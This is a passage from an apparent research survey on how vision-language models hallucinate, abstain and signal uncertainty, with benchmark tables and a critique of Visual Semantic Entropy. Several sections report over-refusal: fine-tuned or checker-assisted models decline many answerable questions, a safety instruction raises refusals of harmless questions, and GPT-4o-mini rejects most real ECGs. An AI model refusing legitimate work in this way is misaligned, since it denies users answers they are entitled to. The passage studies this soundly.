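For CLIP, the important comparison is between entropy on the shuffled regions it labels Human and entropy on the real faces it labels Human. If entropy is no higher on the shuffled regions, users cannot use it to tell that the evidence has disappeared.

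### Missing and mismatched images in newer models

The generative models in the pareidolia study are old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions written about images in 20 subject areas but sent without the images. On average, every model described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use with benchmarks raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

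The invented content was also skewed toward disease. For each of five kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose an image that was missing. Its answers described disease much more often than a normal result or a refusal, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. Like Qwen2-VL with its person by the window, Gemini repeatedly filled the gap with the same kind of content. But the questions assumed that there was an image, and the test did not include face-like objects, so it does not show how often these models would call an outlet Human.

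*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, each with its correct image and three controls: a black image, a wrong image from the same subject area and a wrong image from another area. Another AI model judged whether each response treated the wrong or missing image as if it supported the question. Across the three controls, it marked 45% to 88% of responses as unsupported, depending on the model. These rates are probably too high, because human annotators agreed with only about 60% of its "unsupported" verdicts in a sample.

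Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later model from the same family as Qwen2-VL, gave unsupported answers for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same area and 24% of wrong images from another area. As with the colour patches, the input with the least content produced the most unsupported answers. Larger versions did better, but the overall rate, 45% at 7 billion parameters, was still 28% at 72 billion.

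Instructions had a large effect here too. Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly raised its rate from 45% to 90% on a separate set of questions. The pareidolia prompts also require a one-word answer with no explanation, so they may have produced some Human answers that models would have qualified if allowed to say more.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained the model to decline, but one control was not enough. When the training examples were correct images and black ones, the model declined on every black image but gave unsupported answers for 92% of wrong images. It had learned to recognize blank pictures rather than to check whether a picture supports the question. Training on all the controls reduced the overall rate of unsupported answers to 6%, but the model also declined 22% of questions with the correct image, up from 2%.

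### Responses inside the model

Removing an image can also help identify unsupported answers that a model gives when the image is present. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked the same question with and without the image. If the two answers matched and used similar words, the researchers labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like, meaning it probably did not depend on the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the model's internal activations.

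A linear probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of responses to reworded versions of one question, where chance is 50%. A probe that used the difference between the two responses reached 92% and 77%, but a deployed system would normally have only one response to judge. The label is also uncertain, as Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge, since a model can guess correctly without an image and then give the same answer with the image because it has seen the evidence.

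In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed white noise to models that learn from images without labels and turn each small patch of an image into a vector of features. Every pixel in white noise is independent, so any pattern in the features that extends across neighbouring patches must come from the model. The researchers found smooth waves in DINOv3 and grid-like patterns in DINOv2.

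Lin and colleagues compared the average features from two sets of noise images to measure how much of this response stayed the same whatever the noise. The recurring share in the final layers averaged 0.22 for the original DINO models, 0.76 for DINOv2 and 0.95 for DINOv3. They trace the difference to a training task in which the model predicts the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. In pairs of networks that differed only in this task, the network trained with it had a much stronger noise pattern.

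The patterns also affect ordinary photographs. Reducing their influence, without retraining, let a DINOv3 model's features locate an object in 68.1% of photographs, up from 42.5%. "Pareidolic" is an analogy, because the effect does not involve seeing faces and the models do not choose among categories. The result cannot explain why CLIP or Qwen2-VL answers Human, but it shows that a vision model can impose the same structure on input that contains none.

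*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) takes a related approach to hallucination. It uses heavily perturbed inputs to study what a transformer adds to them, and sparse autoencoders to separate the internal activations into features that researchers can examine individually. Such methods could show whether a shuffled outlet activates the same features as a real human face, which researchers can't tell from the answer "Human" alone.

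## Degraded and out-of-scope images: letting a model answer "unknown"

Chen and colleagues' prompts gave the models an "Other" category but no way to decline. Wang and Nalisnick tested what generative VLMs do when the prompt lets them answer "unknown" (*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, 2026). Most of their images are degraded or out of scope rather than ambiguous like the outlet, but the study still shows how much a wrong label can depend on whether the prompt allowed the model to withhold one.

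### Four tasks

In the version of May 2025, Wang and Nalisnick tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters, Qwen 2 with 7 billion, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 72 billion. They used only the text of each reply, so in the main tests a model either gave a label or answered "unknown". There were four tasks:

- **Noisy photographs.** The models sorted 1,000 ImageNet photographs into CIFAR-10's ten categories while the researchers added more and more random noise. They repeated the test with blur, pixelation and a fourth kind of corruption.
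- **Out-of-scope photographs.** Of 3,000 clean ImageNet photographs, 1,800 fitted a CIFAR-10 category and 1,200 did not.
- **Heart traces.** The models classified 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal or abnormal. Mixed in with them were 500 scribbles made by joining random points.
- **Galaxies.** The models sorted 5,000 telescope images into four shapes.

The added instruction for the noisy photographs and the galaxies was to return "unknown" "if you find an image very ambiguous and cannot confidently classify it". For the other two tasks, it was to return "unknown" when an image fitted none of the categories or did not look like an ECG.

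### Rejecting out-of-scope images

Precision here is the share of rejected images that were out of scope, and recall is the share of out-of-scope images that the model rejected. The approximate counts in the last two columns come from these two figures and the number of images.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Out-of-scope photographs given a label (of 1,200) | Valid photographs rejected (of 1,800) |
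|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.991 | 0.718 | 338 | 8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.964 | 0.757 | 292 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.993 | 0.782 | 262 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.982 | 0.967 | 40 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.976 | 0.986 | 17 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.964 | 0.974 | 31 | 44 |

No model rejected more than 2.5% of the valid photographs, so a general tendency to reject images does not explain these results. The weaker models labeled more than a fifth of the out-of-scope photographs instead of rejecting them.

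These prompts let the model reason in writing before it answered. When Wang and Nalisnick asked for the label alone, recall fell from 0.757 to 0.215 for Qwen 2 and from 0.718 to 0.492 for Llama 3.2. When they asked for a caption first, recall rose to about 0.9 for both. They conclude that these two older models need to put an image into words before they can judge whether to reject it. But recall also fell for Qwen 2.5 3B, from 0.782 to 0.549, so size may matter as well as age. Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini did equally well with all three prompts.

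The ECG results were very different.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Real ECGs rejected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.698 | 0.308 | 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.598 | 1.000 | 336 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.907 | 0.972 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.398 | 1.000 | 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.360 | 1.000 | 889 |

A model that answered "unknown" every time would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.33. GPT-4o-mini came close to that, although it had rejected only 2% of valid photographs. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection, but their prompt also told the models to answer "unknown" if they could not classify a signal as normal or abnormal. A model that cannot read ECGs would be following the instruction by rejecting them, even though rejecting valid ones lowers its precision. Qwen 2 7B's near-perfect score shows that it can tell an ECG from a scribble,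 but not whether it can tell a healthy heart from a diseased one.

### When the prompt forces a choice

When the prompt asked for one of two diagnoses and didn't allow rejection, Qwen 2.5 3B classified a scribble as if it were an ECG. After Wang and Nalisnick added one line allowing rejection, the same model answered "unknown" and described the image as something other than an ECG. Its original answer was therefore poor evidence that it had mistaken the scribble for an ECG.

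The prompt for the noisy photographs likewise states that the image belongs to one of the ten classes. A model that follows the prompt must pick the likeliest class, even if it can identify almost nothing in the image. Suppose that, with "unknown" allowed, it would assign 0.70 to "unknown", 0.24 to frog and 0.06 to the other nine classes together. If the prompt removes "unknown" and the model rescales the rest, frog gets 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. This looks like high confidence, but it is conditional on one of the ten classes being right. Real models may not rescale in exact proportion, but any confidence or entropy calculated over a closed list has this limitation.

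*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compares eight ways of estimating uncertainty across 12 VLMs that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. Consistent with the account above, when the researchers hid the correct option, accuracy collapsed but the measured uncertainty barely changed.

Qwen2-VL called every plain colour patch Human even when Chen and colleagues' prompt with definitions offered "none of the above", so obedience to the prompt does not explain every confident error. That prompt also demanded a one-word answer, the format in which Qwen 2 did worst at rejecting photographs. The errors could come from this format or from a tendency to default to Human. Nobody has yet tested which by giving Qwen2-VL the same patches with room to reason and permission to answer "unknown".

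### Noisy photographs and the cost of rejection

Wang and Nalisnick plot each model's accuracy and rejection rate against noise level. Without an instruction to reject, some models still declined the noisiest photographs, but accuracy fell substantially as noise increased. With the instruction, accuracy on the photographs the models answered was much higher, and Wang and Nalisnick describe it as near-perfect in several settings. The pattern was similar for the other corruptions. Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2 were again the exceptions. When asked for only the label, they rejected few noisy photographs and their accuracy hardly improved.

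An earlier workshop abstract, *Vision language models can implicitly quantify aleatoric uncertainty* (Wang and Nalisnick), presented this as evidence that VLMs can identify ambiguous inputs. The photographs are a weak test of that, because each shows a definite object under the noise and the researchers measured difficulty by noise level, not by how much people disagreed about the label. The result also depends on how the model expresses doubt. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) found that VLMs were mostly overconfident when asked to state their confidence in their answers about corrupted images.

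A model can also be highly accurate on the images it answers while answering "unknown" on many it would have labeled correctly. Suppose a model labels 1,000 noisy photographs and gets 600 right. Here are two ways it might use an "unknown" option, assuming its labels stay the same whenever it answers.

| | Answers | Correct answers | Accuracy among answers | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
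| No option to reject | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | none |
| Selective rejection | 600 | 570 | 95% | 30 |
| Excessive rejection | 100 | 99 | 99% | 501 |

The last row has the highest accuracy, but the model has rejected more than four-fifths of the images it would have classified correctly. Rejecting photographs at random would leave accuracy at about 60%, so a large rise shows that a model mostly rejects the images it would get wrong. To calculate how many correct answers are lost, we also need coverage. The loss is the original number correct minus the product of coverage, accuracy among answers and the number of images.

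A rejection rate doesn't show how many correct answers were lost, because the model might have labeled a rejected image either correctly or incorrectly. In the tests on clean photographs, at most 44 of 1,800 valid images were rejected, so at most 44 correct answers could have been lost. The loss could be much larger on real ECGs, where GPT-4o-mini rejected 889 of 1,000 traces. Since 500 of the traces were normal and 500 abnormal, random guessing would have labeled about half of the rejected ones correctly, though those answers would be useless to a doctor.

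### Caption diversity

An "unknown" reply does not show how close a model came to answering. To get a graded score, Wang and Nalisnick measure how much a model's descriptions of an image vary:

1. They ask the model for a short description of the image 20 times, with random sampling so that the wording can change.
2. A separate language model turns each caption into a vector that represents its meaning.
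3. They calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of captions, average these similarities and subtract the average from 1.

In symbols, for n captions with vectors e₁ to eₙ,

diversity = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum is over all pairs with i < j. If all 190 pairs of captions have a similarity of 0.9, the diversity is 0.10. If ten captions describe a frog and ten describe a truck, with similarities of 0.9 within each set and 0.3 between them, it is 0.42.

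Caption diversity rose with noise in all the models, and the photographs that a model rejected had more varied captions than those it labelled. This supports using caption diversity to predict which images a model will reject. Wang and Nalisnick also propose using it to predict whether the "unknown" option will work in a new domain. If captions become more varied as images become more ambiguous, the model should be able to reject the ambiguous ones, but if diversity stays flat, the option will probably not help.

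The researchers say that this requires no labelled data, which is true of the score itself, but a developer still needs some way to tell which images are more ambiguous. Adding noise is enough for photographs. For galaxies, the researchers used the annotators' votes, which are a kind of label.

Captions can vary for other reasons too. One caption of a clear photograph of a busy street might mention the bus, and the next the shops. Captions can also all be wrong in the same way, which makes diversity low. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning, shares this weakness.

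### Galaxies: disagreement that the captions do not show

Galaxy Zoo 2 is a collection of galaxy images that volunteers classified by answering a series of questions about each one. Wang and Nalisnick chose images whose most popular classification was smooth and round, smooth and cigar-shaped, a disk seen edge-on, or a spiral without a central bar. They divided these into three groups by volunteer agreement: above 0.75, between 0.5 and 0.75, and below 0.5. In the prompt, they described the four shapes, told the model it was an expert astronomer, and allowed it to answer "unknown".

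The models' accuracy fell substantially as the volunteers agreed less about a galaxy. Letting the models answer "unknown" brought only a marginal improvement. Caption diversity was about the same whether or not the volunteers agreed. The researchers also measured confidence by sampling several classifications of each image and checking how strongly those classifications favoured one shape, and this too barely changed with agreement.

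Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models haven't learned enough about galaxies to detect when an image is ambiguous. A model can't detect that a smooth-looking galaxy might be a faint spiral unless it has learned what faint spiral arms look like. Otherwise, it may describe a contested galaxy in the same few words as a clear one. The ambiguity is aleatoric because it comes from the image, but a gap in what the model has learned can hide it. Here, the repeated answers did not reveal uncertainty from the gap itself either.

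This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers cite work in which a CLIP model trained further on galaxies classified them better than a general-purpose one, but that result concerns accuracy. A direct test would train a VLM on galaxies and check whether its captions began to vary on the contested ones.

The answer options could also explain some of the mismatch. Volunteers might disagree over whether a spiral has a central bar, but the prompt has no option for a barred spiral. A model could then reasonably assign high confidence to "spiral without a bar" as the best of the four options, even though people were divided. The options cannot explain all of the mismatch, because they do not explain why accuracy fell on the contested images.

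A developer can't assume that a model will be cautious in a field it knows little about. On ECGs, GPT-4o-mini answered "unknown" to nearly everything, but on galaxies having that option barely helped. Caption diversity correctly predicted that rejection would work on noisy photographs and fail on galaxies, but two kinds of image are little evidence that it is a reliable predictor.

### Abstention in newer models

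Larger models from 2025 still rarely abstain unless the prompt pushes them to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) took questions from two benchmarks, one on science and engineering images and one on long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable. For example, they masked part of a diagram, removed a page or rewrote a question to ask about something absent. They compared a standard prompt, which left models free to abstain, with a strict one that stated consequences for wrong answers.

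| Model and benchmark | Answerable questions answered correctly: standard, strict | Unanswerable questions declined: standard, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, science | 60.7%, 59.7% | 1.2%, 41.7% |
| GPT-5, science | 68.3%, 61.8% | 4.9%, 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, science | 50.0%, 47.3% | 4.0%, 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | 67.3%, 64.6% | 17.0%, 71.2% |
| GPT-5, documents | 62.9%, 61.2% | 2.0%, 53.5% |
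| Qwen 2.5 32B, documents | 58.2%, 59.8% | 3.6%, 37.9% |

The strict prompt reduced the share of correct answers by at most 6.5 points. GPT-5 declined about 11% of the answerable science questions, more than the drop in correct answers, so it would probably have gotten many of them wrong anyway. But even with this prompt, all three models answered more than half of the unanswerable science questions.

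Adding a second copy of the model to check each answer had the opposite result. With a single check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 82.9% of the unanswerable science questions under the standard prompt, but the share of answerable questions it got right fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. The reported rates imply that, with the check, it declined about half of the answerable questions. An evaluator who looked only at the unanswerable questions would see a large improvement.

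Abstention also depended on the kind of evidence that was missing. With the strict prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the science questions that researchers had rewritten to be unanswerable. It declined 43.3% when they had blurred, darkened or obscured the image, and only 26.2% when they had masked or cropped it. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models abstain when a question is plainly broken but try to answer when some of the evidence is still visible. These results for degraded images are less encouraging than those for the noisy photographs, but the tasks are also much harder, since naming a frog needs only a rough outline and reading a circuit diagram may depend on one small label.

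He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, compared answering a question with judging whether it can be answered. They used unedited photographs and AI-written questions, half of them unanswerable; a manual check of 100 test examples found 93% of the annotations accurate. When three closed-source models simply received each question, they abstained on 16.3% of the unanswerable ones and 2.0% of the answerable ones. When the prompt instead asked whether the question was answerable, they said no to 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, but also to 31.6% of the answerable ones. The change helped on this balanced set, raising overall accuracy at separating the two kinds from 57.2% to 81.7%. If 95% of the questions were answerable, the same rates would lower accuracy from about 94% to about 70%.

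For eight open-source models, the same change raised the rate of correct abstention from 11.4% to 78.0%, but it raised the share of answerable questions they wrongly rejected from zero to 22.8%. He and Chen also found that some of the models' internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions even when the models answered both. This supports the view that when a model is forced or expected to answer, its response can hide a distinction it is able to make.

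In other tests, models were poor at choosing when to abstain. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) asked models about the positions of objects, including some hidden behind other objects, and reports that no model's abstentions exceeded 55% on both precision and recall. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) let models answer yes, no or unknown about degraded images. Some hardly ever chose "unknown", while others chose it often when the degradation was severe.

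### Refusal and missing evidence

A higher refusal rate does not show that a model has detected what is missing from the image. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 900 questions whose images lacked the information needed to answer them, and varied only the added instruction. The table shows how often the models refused when the instruction came before the question.

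| Added instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| Refuse if the image lacks evidence | 40.9% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Refuse if the request should not be answered | 55.3% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| Refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally | 27.1% | 32.9% | 33.1% |

The smallest model refused more often when the instruction did not mention evidence. Even the instruction about harmful requests nearly doubled its refusal rate, although the questions were harmless. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered the refusal rate by about 8 points in both InternVL models but raised it by 15 points in Qwen. A refusal rate measured with one prompt therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording and where the instruction appears.

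Training had larger effects. After supervised fine-tuning, the three models refused 88% to 95% of the questions without any added instruction, but up to 31% of a model's responses both refused and attempted an answer. Suresh and colleagues checked for indiscriminate refusal by asking the trained models to describe 176 images, and none refused. Describing an image is easy, though, so the test does not show whether the models would refuse difficult questions that the image does answer.

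Matched pairs of questions give a better test. *Dr. No* (2026) uses the MM-UPD benchmark, which pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version, such as one missing the correct option. Its "dual accuracy" metric gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the other, so a model that always answers or always refuses scores zero. The unsolvable versions still need careful construction. A classifier that He and Chen trained on MM-UPD's questions and options, without the images, predicted which questions were answerable about 90% of the time, so a model could score well on these pairs without checking the picture.

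## Repeated sampling on misleading images: answers that agree and are wrong

Caption diversity compares a model's descriptions of an image. A developer can apply the same idea to a specific question by sampling several answers and checking whether they mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns this check into a score called semantic entropy. The score detects mistakes that vary from one sample to the next, but a model that misreads a picture may give the same wrong answer every time.

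### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed the score for text-only language models. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ. The researchers used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" both name the capital of France, so they belong together. Another language model judges whether one answer implies the other.
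3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. If the model doesn't reveal its probabilities, use each group's share of the samples instead.

With shares, the formula is

SE = −Σ wₖ ln wₖ

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a developer shows a VLM a photograph of a bag and asks ten times what the object is. All ten answers are "pouch", so they form one group and semantic entropy is zero. The developer then makes ten slightly altered copies of the photograph and samples one answer for each. Five answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and two are "pocket", so semantic entropy is 1.03 nats. An abstention rule would accept the answer in the first test and probably reject it in the second, although the object and the question are the same.

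The entropy also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Pouch" implies "bag" but not the reverse, so they are counted as separate answers. A looser rule would merge them and lower the entropy to 0.50.

Across 30 combinations of text models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024). Answering "pouch" all ten times for a bag is a consistent mistake.

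Answers can also match when an image has more than one reading. *Looking Beyond the One* reports that VLMs with default sampling settings consistently under-report ambiguity, even when a question could refer to several things in the picture.

### Pictures that contradict the expected answer

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a dataset designed to lead models into consistent mistakes. It has 300 questions, each with three generated images. One image fits the answer that most people would guess without looking, and the other two contradict it. For example, a question about the shape of a soccer ball comes with pictures of an ordinary ball and a ring-shaped one. In the main version, a sentence before the question states a fact that suggests the answer people would guess.

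When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4o the questions without the images, it gave the expected answer 92% of the time and never gave the correct answer for either misleading image. With the images, it got 66% of the misleading ones right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the models they tested, at 70%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B got 30% and people got 98%.

The human score affects how to interpret any uncertainty measured on ViLP. The June 2026 paper on the Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE) method describes these images as highly ambiguous, but Luo and colleagues say they are unambiguous to people. A ring-shaped ball is clearly a ring and, like the duck in the forest, calls for a confident and correct answer. A high uncertainty score on it can therefore warn of an error, but does not reflect human disagreement.

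### Low entropy in the visually confident group

The VSE paper first tested whether semantic entropy misses errors when a model's internal representation of the image is confident. A VLM divides an image into patches and gives its language model a vector for each one, known as a visual token. The researchers took the vectors for these tokens from the language model's final layer and passed them through the output layer that normally predicts the next word. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a distribution over the vocabulary for each visual token. Visual entropy is the average entropy of these distributions.

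They then took misleading ViLP images on which the model had answered wrongly and compared the fifth with the lowest visual entropy to the fifth with the highest. Semantic entropy was low in the visually confident group (low visual entropy), even though every answer was wrong. The developers conclude that confident visual vectors make the sampled answers vary less.

Adding noise to the images restored some of the variation in the answers. On ViLP, average entropy rose by 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3. On a second set of misleading images, VLMs Are Biased, it rose by 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.09 for Gemma 3, although the Gemma 3 increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). These changes are small. When one of ten matching answers switches, entropy rises by 0.33 nats, so a single switch on about half the questions would produce an average rise of 0.16.

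The logit lens depends on the output layer being able to translate a visual token into words. That layer was trained to predict text, and training on images and text often applies no loss to its output at image positions. A concentrated distribution there might mean that the patch clearly resembles a pouch, or it might have little to do with what the patch shows. Averaging also gives every patch equal weight, so if a bag covers a tenth of the picture and the rest is plain wall, visual entropy mostly reflects the wall patches.

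The groups are also relative, so the lowest fifth of any set would count as visually confident even if the whole set had high entropy. The developers repeated the test with the lowest and highest 10% and 30% and still found that noise raised entropy, so the result doesn't depend on one cutoff. But the association does not establish that the visual vectors cause the answers to agree. A familiar-looking object could produce both low visual entropy and a repeated wrong answer.

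### Rewording the question or altering the image

*VL-Uncertainty* (2024) had already proposed changing the input between samples. It blurs the image by different amounts, rewords the question, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. The changes are meant to preserve the input's meaning, so that any variation in the answers comes from the model's uncertainty.

VSE's developers object that most of the variation comes from the wording. To test this, they encoded each image and question together as one vector and measured how far it moved when they changed the image or the question. In one comparison, the average cosine distance was 0.056 for reworded questions and 0.012 for images with added noise. On ViLP the distances were 0.060 and 0.015, and on VLMs Are Biased they were 0.119 and 0.029. They used eight rewordings and eight noisy images for each original,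 so the difference is not due to unequal numbers of variants.

The strength of the noise might explain the difference. The developers chose noise that changes the image only slightly, and stronger noise would move the vector further. These rewordings moved the vector further than this amount of noise did, but that doesn't show that rewording is a worse probe at every strength. To test this, researchers could increase the noise until it moved the vector as far as rewording does, then compare how well each predicts errors.

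The developers also arranged answers in grids, with a row for each wording and a column for each altered image. In their examples, all the answers in a row fell into one group of meanings, and the group changed only when the wording did. The grids are more direct evidence than the distances because they show the answers themselves.

Cluster purity summarizes such a grid by measuring, for each group of answers, the largest share that comes from one wording or from one image. The two shares are comparable only if the grid has as many wordings as images. Suppose there are five wordings and ten images, and all 50 answers mean the same thing. Each wording supplies 20% of the group and each image supplies 10%, so purity is twice as high for wording although neither had any effect. Very small groups also make purity misleading, since a group with one answer has a purity of 100% for both wording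 and image. Purity therefore needs to be compared with its value when the same answers are shuffled at random around the grid.

### How Visual Semantic Entropy works

VSE keeps the question fixed and alters only the image. The model first answers the original image with its most probable words, and this is the answer that the score is supposed to assess. The developers then make ten copies of the image, add a different pattern of Gaussian noise to each (a small random change to every pixel) and sample one answer per copy. They group these answers by meaning and choose a prototype for each group, the answer with the smallest total distance to the others in it. The score is

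u = Σ wₖ wⱼ d(pₖ, pⱼ)

where the sum is over all ordered pairs of different groups, w is a group's share of the answers, and d is the distance in meaning between two prototypes. A language model trained to judge implication supplies the distances.

In the bag example, the shares are 0.5 for "pouch", 0.3 for "bag" and 0.2 for "pocket". Suppose the distances are 0.2 between pouch and bag, 0.5 between pouch and pocket, and 0.6 between bag and pocket. The score is then 2 × (0.030 + 0.050 + 0.036), or 0.23. If the answers had been "pouch", "lamp" and "dog", with the same shares and a distance of 0.9 between each pair, the score would be 0.56. Semantic entropy would be 1.03 in both cases.

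Shi, Yue and colleagues found that the number of groups dominates the score in the version of semantic entropy based on shares, so it cannot recognize benign ambiguity, where answers vary but remain coherent. VSE addresses this weakness by using distances, which make near-synonyms count for less. However, using distances also makes VSE depend heavily on the model that compares the answers. For Qwen2.5-VL, replacing the implication model with cosine similarity between sentence vectors lowered VSE's AUROC from 0.783 to 0.685.

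### Results on five datasets

The developers tested five open models on A-OKVQA, whose questions require both an image and general knowledge. The AUROCs below measure how well each model's uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.724 |
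| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.792 |

VSE did best with every model, but its lead over the best earlier method ranged from 0.073 down to 0.009. The best earlier method varied between models, so someone who had to pick one in advance would gain more from VSE than these leads suggest. On OK-VQA, a similar dataset, VSE led by between 0.009 and 0.020 for the four models tested. The developers report results for only Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 on the other three datasets: MM-Vet, which tests combined skills such as reading text and reasoning about positions, and the two sets of misleading images.

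| Dataset and model | Semantic entropy | VSE |
|---|---|---|
| ViLP, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP, Gemma 3 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| VLMs Are Biased, Gemma 3 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

The developers describe the improvements on misleading images as large in all settings, but for Gemma 3 on ViLP, AUROC rises by only 0.005. This gain is negligible because the sampling error of an AUROC of this size is about 0.02, assuming half of ViLP's 900 answers (300 questions with three images each) are wrong. The gain for Qwen2.5-VL is substantial, but an AUROC of 0.65 still means that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one about a third of the time.

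VSE needs eleven model calls per question, one for the answer and ten for the noisy images. Semantic entropy with ten samples needs the same number. Results improved with more noisy images, up to 15 to 20, which would require 16 to 21 calls. Grouping and scoring the answers took 0.24 seconds.

### What the noise contributes

VSE changes both the images and the formula. The developers tested each change separately on A-OKVQA.

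| Model | Semantic entropy: original, noisy images | VSE formula: original, noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702, 0.761 | 0.711, 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732, 0.775 | 0.745, 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747, 0.788 | 0.762, 0.798 |

Most of the improvement comes from the noise. Once the images are noisy, the new formula adds between 0.003 and 0.022. A developer who already uses semantic entropy could therefore get most of the benefit by altering the image between samples.

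The developers also report that noise improved a third score, which compares every pair of answers without choosing prototypes, by as much as 0.095. But the starting values in this test do not match the main results. For Gemma 3, the pairwise score starts at 0.651 in this test but is 0.700 in the main results. For Qwen2.5-VL, noise raised it from 0.700 to 0.720 in this test, but the main results give 0.744 without noise. If the main results are right, noise made this model's score worse.

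Other kinds of alteration worked too. With Qwen2.5-VL, blur gave an AUROC of 0.749, small rotations and shifts 0.759, colour changes 0.764 and noise 0.783. Hiding patches of the image reached 0.793, but that is the best result from a range of strengths, so it may be slightly too high.

Another test added noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answers, or only to the rest of the image. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise on the objects, 0.752 with noise elsewhere and 0.783 with noise everywhere. The 0.783 matches the result for Qwen2.5-VL, whose AUROC without noise was 0.711. Noise outside the relevant objects therefore produced more than half of the improvement seen with noise everywhere.

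The developers argue that VSE reflects visual ambiguity rather than instability caused by noise, because scores from noise on the objects correlated with scores from noise on the whole image (r = 0.6). This leaves nearly two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Some of the effect of noise outside an object may be legitimate, since surroundings can help identify it, but VSE probably also measures how easily any disturbance changes the model's answer. That is useful for catching errors, although a high score does not show that people would disagree about the picture.

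### Errors that survive every change

If the model answers "pouch" for all ten noisy copies, the answers form a single group and VSE is zero. The developers give one example of a wrong answer with low VSE and another of a right answer with high VSE, which the model seems to have reached by chance.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and gets 100 wrong. Noise changes some of its answers on 60 of the questions it got wrong and 60 of those it got right, while its answers to the rest are the same in every copy. Rejecting every score above zero leaves 240 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 25% to 14%. No threshold can separate those 40 errors from the 240 right answers, because they all score zero. If the 40 errors all follow the expected answer, such as "sphere" for a ring-shaped ball, while the rejected errors varied, abstention also increases the share of errors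 that follow the expected answer.

Mild noise probably won't correct errors of this kind, because it preserves whatever in the image misled the model. A noisy image of a ring-shaped ball still shows the panels of a soccer ball. Even stronger changes may not help, since the smaller CLIP model in Chen and colleagues' study still classified most of the face-like regions as Human after blurring.

Stronger changes can also disturb correct answers. Increasing the standard deviation of VSE's noise from 20 to as much as 500 lowered AUROC slightly. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy on ViLP's misleading images dropped rapidly as they increased the blurring, shrinking or pixelation. To answer these questions correctly, a model has to detect the detail that contradicts its expectation, and heavy blurring removes that detail.

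### Removing the relevant evidence

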